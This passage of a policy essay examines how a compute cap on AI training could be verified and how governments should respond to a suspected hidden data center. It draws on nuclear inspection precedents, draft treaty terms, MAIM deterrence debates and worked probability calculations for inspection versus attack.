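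Electricity records could show how much computing was possible, but not what it was for. Suppose a site with H100s used 10 MW for its computing equipment over 30 days. That would power about 6,900 chips, which at 40 percent of their maximum speed would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about seven times the draft treaty's limit. The site could have broken the limit, but it could also have spent the month answering users' questions with an existing model, which the treaty would allow, or running scientific simulations.

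If spies obtained the trained model itself, they would have better evidence, though still not proof. Training takes about six FLOP for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token, or fragment of text, that it learns from. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to:

10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 2.4 trillion tokens

Investigators can count the parameters in the file, but the file does not record how many tokens the developer used. It also doesn't prove where the training took place, or that it happened after the treaty came into force. To establish these facts, they would need the training logs or people who had worked on the project. The owner could dismiss the logs as forgeries, as Iran did with its nuclear archive.

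Digital evidence can also disappear much faster. Syria took seven weeks to clear Al Kibar, and inspectors still found uranium there the following year. The owner of a data center could erase its records before inspectors arrived, and the building would retain no trace of them. Moving the hardware would be slower and more visible. In standard eight-chip servers, 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, so removing them would take many trucks. A cluster of 5,000 would weigh only about 80 tonnes and need far fewer.

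A suspicious site may also turn out to be innocent, as the tunnels at Kumchang-ri did. Scher and Thiergart note that some data centers run governments' classified networks. A state obeying the cap might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into one of these, so a refusal would be harder to interpret than Syria's. Inspectors could look only for AI chips, but the host might worry about what else they would see.

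Inspectors with regular access to a site could also measure the power and data going to each group of chips, or repeat parts of a declared training run on a trusted computer to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues warn that the technical methods can probably still be evaded and need much more research. Repeating a run also requires an honest record of it, which the owner of a secret site would not have provided.

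*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a rule that would create such a record. Developers would have to file a cryptographic commitment with an independent body for every saved version of a model and the data used to train it. A commitment is a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the file but lets anyone who later receives the file check that nobody has changed it. An honest state accused of secret training could then show that its known models came from declared runs. The rule would not reveal a model that its owner kept secret, because the operator of a hidden site would file nothing.

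## What should governments do when they find a hidden data center?

A government that finds a hidden data center should demand access within days and have the host stop running the chips during the inspection. Attacking first would rarely make sense, because an inspection could show that the suspicion was wrong, and the owner may already have copied the trained model elsewhere. Fordow and Al Kibar are more useful for deciding the order of these steps than how quickly to take them. Inspectors entered Fordow 31 days after its exposure and reached Al Kibar nine months after the strike. A data center's owner could finish many training runs or truck the chips away in less time.

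### A 100 MW building and 70 percent confidence

Suppose a compute cap is in force and two allied governments suspect a third state, the host, of breaking it. One government's intelligence service has satellite images of a large building with its own substation and cooling equipment for about 100 MW. The other government's service has a source who says AI chips arrived there last month. The host has declared nothing. Together, the services estimate a 70 percent chance that the site is training AI above the cap.

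A site of that size could run about 57,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $1.8 billion. It could also be an ordinary data center, a cryptocurrency mine or a classified government network.

Before anyone acts on the 70 percent estimate, the two services need to compare sources. If each started at even odds and reached 70 percent on independent evidence, the combined estimate should be about 84 percent, because the odds multiply. If both relied on the same informant, it should stay at 70 percent. In 2007 the CIA could match Israel's photographs of Al Kibar with US satellite images, and the same kind of check would work here.

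Leaders should also ask for separate estimates of whether the chips are there and whether the host is using them for forbidden training, to avoid the confusion that the CIA's two confidence levels caused over Al Kibar. Undeclared chips are enough to justify an inspection, but the case for force depends on whether forbidden training is happening.

### Whom to tell first

Israel told the United States about Al Kibar but never told the IAEA. The governments that exposed Fordow briefed the agency shortly before their announcement, so inspectors knew what to ask for. Briefing inspectors before going public suits a hidden data center better, provided the inspectors can keep the secret from the host country.

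The most detailed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes that difficult. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The treaty's inspectorate would have to share everything it learned with the United States and China, the treaty's two leading members. A state that reported a suspected site in either country would therefore alert the host. An agreement could avoid this by letting states submit evidence under seal until the inspection begins.

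Governments may also be reluctant to accuse anyone. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 33 arms control treaties. They note that states have historically not demanded challenge inspections, which are inspections of a suspected site at another state's request, when a great power backed the violator. They propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. The monitors would watch power grids, chip exports and cloud services.

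Syria, which had Russia and China on its side at the IAEA, is a good argument for an automatic rule. With one, the agency's director general would not have had to decide whether to request a special inspection. But such a rule would work less well for a hidden site, whose owner can generate electricity privately and stay out of the grid data. In the invented case, half the evidence came from a human source, and no automatic monitor would have found that evidence.

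That source also needs protection before anyone confronts the host. More than 13 years after the disclosure of Fordow, Iran hanged the man it blamed for revealing it. The draft treaty would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but that helps only if they can leave in time.

### How long to wait for better evidence

Waiting strengthened the case against Fordow, because Iran kept installing equipment that only an enrichment plant needs. Governments that find a hidden data center while it is still empty also have reason to wait. The draft treaty does not ban empty data centers, so exposing one early would achieve little, and the governments could use the construction period to prepare.

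Waiting becomes much riskier once the chips arrive, because the host may finish training and satellites will reveal little more about what the chips are computing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that inspectors get no warning if they detect a forbidden run only after the owner has trained and copied the model.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying a model with 70 billion parameters over a 1-gigabit connection | 20 minutes |
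| Training with 10²⁴ FLOP at the invented site | 12 hours |
| Training with 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 days |
| Removing 57,000 H100s in about 45 truckloads | A few days |
| Inspectors enter Fordow after its exposure | 31 days |
| Syria clears Al Kibar | 7 weeks |
| Training with 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 weeks |
| The Security Council adopts new sanctions after Fordow's exposure | 8½ months |
| Inspectors reach Al Kibar after the strike | 9 months |
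| Training with 10²⁷ FLOP | 17 months |

The training times assume that H100s run at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Newer chips would do more computing with the same 100 MW, which would shorten all the training times.

At Fordow's pace, inspectors would arrive in time to interrupt only the two largest runs. This site could complete a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP overnight, so no inspection could prevent it. Inspectors could still find the chips and prevent the next run.

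The intelligence services in the hypothetical case should therefore get a fixed period, perhaps ten days, to test their evidence. Ten days is long enough to be useful, since CIA analysts spent about a week trying to prove that Al Kibar was something other than a reactor. If trucks start leaving the site, the governments should stop waiting.

### When to go public

Fordow offers little guidance on when to announce a discovery, because Iran's letter forced the announcement. Syria in 2026 is a better example of how to approach a host government. The Americans raised the hidden uranium privately, so the new government could present its invitation to inspectors as its own decision.

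That bargaining took far longer than a data center would allow. The host could empty a data center within a week, whereas Syria's uranium was of little immediate use to anyone. A private demand is still worthwhile if it comes with a short deadline and someone is watching the roads for equipment being moved out. The two governments could give the host 24 hours to admit inspectors, and could publish their evidence if it refused. Other states could then weigh the refusal as well as the satellite images, which might help persuade those that distrust foreign intelligence, as China did in 2009.

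The governments should request a challenge inspection, as the draft treaty allows, without first asking for an explanation. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. In five days, the invented site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, or its operators could move many of its chips.

### What access to demand

Negotiating access after discovering a hidden data center would take too long. North Korea bargained for months over the tunnels at Kumchang-ri before it let Americans in. The draft treaty settles several terms of access beforehand, partly by borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

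| Term | Draft treaty | Nuclear experience |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect | Iran had a month to alter Fordow |
| Exits | Officials may search people and vehicles leaving | Syria removed equipment from Al Kibar before inspectors came |
| Number of inspections | Up to 20 a year in each country | Syria allowed one visit to Al Kibar, then refused for years |
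| Inspectors | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them | The American team at Kumchang-ri chose its own route |
| Decision to inspect | Consensus of the Executive Council | The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria |

The last term is the weakest because the Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Another version of the draft, *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority. In a council of two, a majority is still both members, so the rule would also have to exclude the accused state from the vote.

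The 24 hours also start only when the Council decides, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. If the host learns of the request while the Council deliberates, it can start loading trucks. Searches at the gate should therefore begin as soon as the request is made. Approving inspectors could cause a similar delay unless both sides have already agreed on a standing list, which the draft provides for.

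Once inside, inspectors should count the chips, record their serial numbers, copy the power records and training logs, and interview the engineers. The logs and interviews would be the best evidence of what the chips had been used for. Inspectors at Fordow never got equivalent access to the plant's original drawings and its designers.

These demands would expose secrets unrelated to the violation. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Moscow offered three. Inspections offered reassurance but also chances to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley argues that an inspected state should be able to check what monitors collect, keep and disclose. He also warns of a vicious circle in which fear of spying limits access, and the doubts this leaves lead to demands for more access.

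### What must stop in the meantime

Sixty-three days after Fordow was exposed, the IAEA's Board asked Iran to stop building it, and Iran ignored the request. A pause would matter more at a data center, because the violation might be under way, and it would also cost the host less, because operators can save a training run and resume it later. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour per H100. At that price, leaving 57,000 H100s idle would cost about $2.7 million a day. The accusing governments could promise to pay that if it turned out there was no violation.

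Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspectorate could ask for clarification, investigate one site closely or demand more intrusive checks than usual. In extreme cases, it could demand that a state turn off some or all of its AI chips. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state cannot escape punishment for a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

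The pause should come first because the invented site could train a model so quickly. The host should stop the jobs, cut the site's outside connections and preserve all records before turning off the power, since a sudden shutdown would wipe the chips' working memory and any evidence in it. Thermal satellite images might show whether a 100 MW site had really shut down. The host could still continue the run on any chips hidden elsewhere.

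### If the host refuses

North Korea, Syria and Iran have all refused to let inspectors into nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation and presume that the state is hiding a worse one.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent states would refuse too. Suppose that 80 percent of states in violation would refuse, along with 30 percent of innocent ones protecting classified work. A refusal would then raise the 70 percent estimate to:

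(0.70 × 0.80) ÷ (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30) ≈ 86 percent

A refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt if the access rules protected the host's secrets better. If they protected secrets well enough that only 5 percent of innocent states refused, the estimate would rise to 97 percent.

Penalties would have to follow quickly. After Fordow's exposure, the Security Council took eight and a half months to adopt new sanctions. In that time, a country with a hidden data center could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP several times over. Daley wants states to agree on consequences beforehand, such as stricter inspections or suspended access to each other's markets. States could make these automatic, so that they would not have to negotiate again after a refusal.

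Under the draft treaty, members would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force. They could then sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb a facility, and the draft cites the 2025 attack on Fordow as a precedent. But it makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Since a training run can finish within days, a government could claim that exception for almost any hidden data center.

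Even inspectors whom everyone trusts may not prevent an attack. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made this point during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He calls this a "last mile" problem and expects AI inspectors to face it too. In the invented case, inspectors might count every chip and governments might still disagree about what the host intended.

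Brundage still supports an inspectorate for AI. He thinks the 2025 crisis might not have happened if the nuclear deal had survived. The deal was meant to give diplomats about a year's warning. He thinks the warning before a dangerous step in AI could be months or only hours, and that nobody knows yet which.

### When would an attack be justified?

A simple rule can show how much certainty an attack would require. Let p be the probability that the site is in violation and H the harm that an attack would avert. C is the cost of hitting an innocent site, and K covers costs that arise either way, such as retaliation. An attack makes sense only if:

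p × H > (1 − p) × C + K

Solving for p gives the minimum probability:

p > (C + K) ÷ (H + C)

H should include only harm that sanctions or a pause would not have prevented. The numbers below are invented and use an arbitrary scale on which the worst harm is 100.

| Action | H | C | K | Minimum p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike before the host has copied anything | 100 | 60 | 30 | 56 percent |
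| Air strike when copies probably exist | 50 | 60 | 30 | 82 percent |
| Sabotage of the cooling or power supply | 40 | 15 | 10 | 45 percent |
| Air strike on a nuclear-armed state | 100 | 60 | 150 | None is high enough |

At 70 percent, the first strike passes the test because 70 is more than 48 (18 + 30), but the second fails because 35 is less than 48. Whether to strike therefore depends as much on whether copies exist as on whether the site is in violation, and intelligence services may know even less about the copies.

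The rule compares attacking with doing nothing, but the governments can also inspect first. Suppose inspectors would find undeclared AI chips at 90 percent of sites in violation, since some hosts would clear the building in time, and would wrongly report them at 5 percent of innocent sites. They would report chips with a probability of:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645

If they did, the probability of a violation would rise to 98 percent. If they found nothing, it would fall to 20 percent, well below the minimum for any of these attacks.

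Using the numbers for the first strike, attacking at once has an expected net benefit of 70 − 48 = 22. Inspecting first and attacking only if the inspectors report chips raises the expected net benefit to about 43, mainly because it avoids most attacks on innocent sites. Attacking at once would be the better choice only if the delay gave a host in violation at least about a one-in-three chance of putting the threat out of reach. Searches at the gate and an immediate pause would reduce that chance.

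Inspecting first could also make an attack unnecessary, a benefit the calculation omits. If inspectors find the chips, they may be able to watch the host switch them off and surrender them.

The rule does not determine how bad a forbidden model would be. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will give H an enormous value, and the minimum probability then falls close to zero. That would justify bombing sites on very weak evidence, including many innocent ones. The draft treaty requires "credible evidence" before an attack but sets no minimum probability of a violation. Daley argues that how much doubt to tolerate is ultimately a political choice, so governments would do better to debate it before they find a site.

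### What attacks on data centers have stopped

Iran attacked data centers during its war with the United States and Israel. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three sites run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), on 1 March 2026. The drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged the third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

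The drone strikes damaged the buildings, cut the power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline six months later. In the Emirates, Amazon had given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three zones. Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators, without destroying the chips.

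But the attacks stopped much less of the computing. One of the three zones in the Emirates kept working normally, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Amazon said in September that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

A state with a hidden data center could do the same only if it had enough chips elsewhere. Amazon has data centers around the world, but under a cap with good chip tracking, the 57,000 chips at the invented site might be all the host had managed to hide. An attack could then end a half-finished training run or delay it for a long time, but it would do little about a finished model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, which fits on a memory stick. Syria had little use for its uranium without the reactor, but the host could still use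 a copied model without the data center, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The damage in the Gulf also shows how hitting an innocent site could harm its customers. Amazon's customers permanently lost data they had stored only in the affected zone. Attacks may make later targets harder to reach, too. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the United Arab Emirates is considering putting data centers underground, as Iran did with its centrifuges at Fordow.

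### Would threats of sabotage work better?

Some researchers think the threat of an attack could prevent the violation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors say they are not advocating attacks, and they see the threat partly as leverage for getting inspections.

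Such leverage has had mixed results in nuclear cases. Syria's new government invited inspectors in under an Israeli threat, while Iran cites the threat of more attacks as a reason to keep them out. Syria may have cooperated because its new leaders had no use for Assad's secrets, whereas the host in the invented case would still want its model.

MAIM would also require states to recognise a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which the United States might mistake for a rush to build superintelligence. Spies could also miss an advance in algorithms that needed few extra chips. If each side feared that the other was about to strike, both would be tempted to strike first.

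MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the theory leaves unclear which developments should trigger sabotage, and that sabotage is unlikely to stop progress for long. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable lead without acting. They expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it, so they think the useful task is to make those threats more stable.

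MIRI's plan relies on threats too. Its essay cites a 2023 article in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would agree not to retaliate against an attack justified under its terms. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they would also have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable action against non-signatories. But non-signatories would not have consented to this, and the UN Charter would still protect them.

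In a case like the invented one, the draft treaty has a clear advantage over MAIM because it sets limits that inspectors can check, such as 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site. Governments would not have to agree on how close the host was to superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drawn on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar purpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, so for now a government that found a worrying data center would be in a situation closer to the one MAIM describes.

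The draft also requires an attacker to publish, as soon as security permits, its reasons and the conditions for stopping. This would let others check the evidence soon after the attack, whereas Israel stayed silent after bombing Al Kibar. But it would also make it harder for the host's leaders not to respond.

Escalation is the greatest danger if the host has nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missile strikes will be the only remaining threat. Unlike Syria and Iran when other states bombed them, the United States and China have nuclear weapons. If a strike risked nuclear war, K would probably exceed H, so even proof of a violation would not justify the attack.
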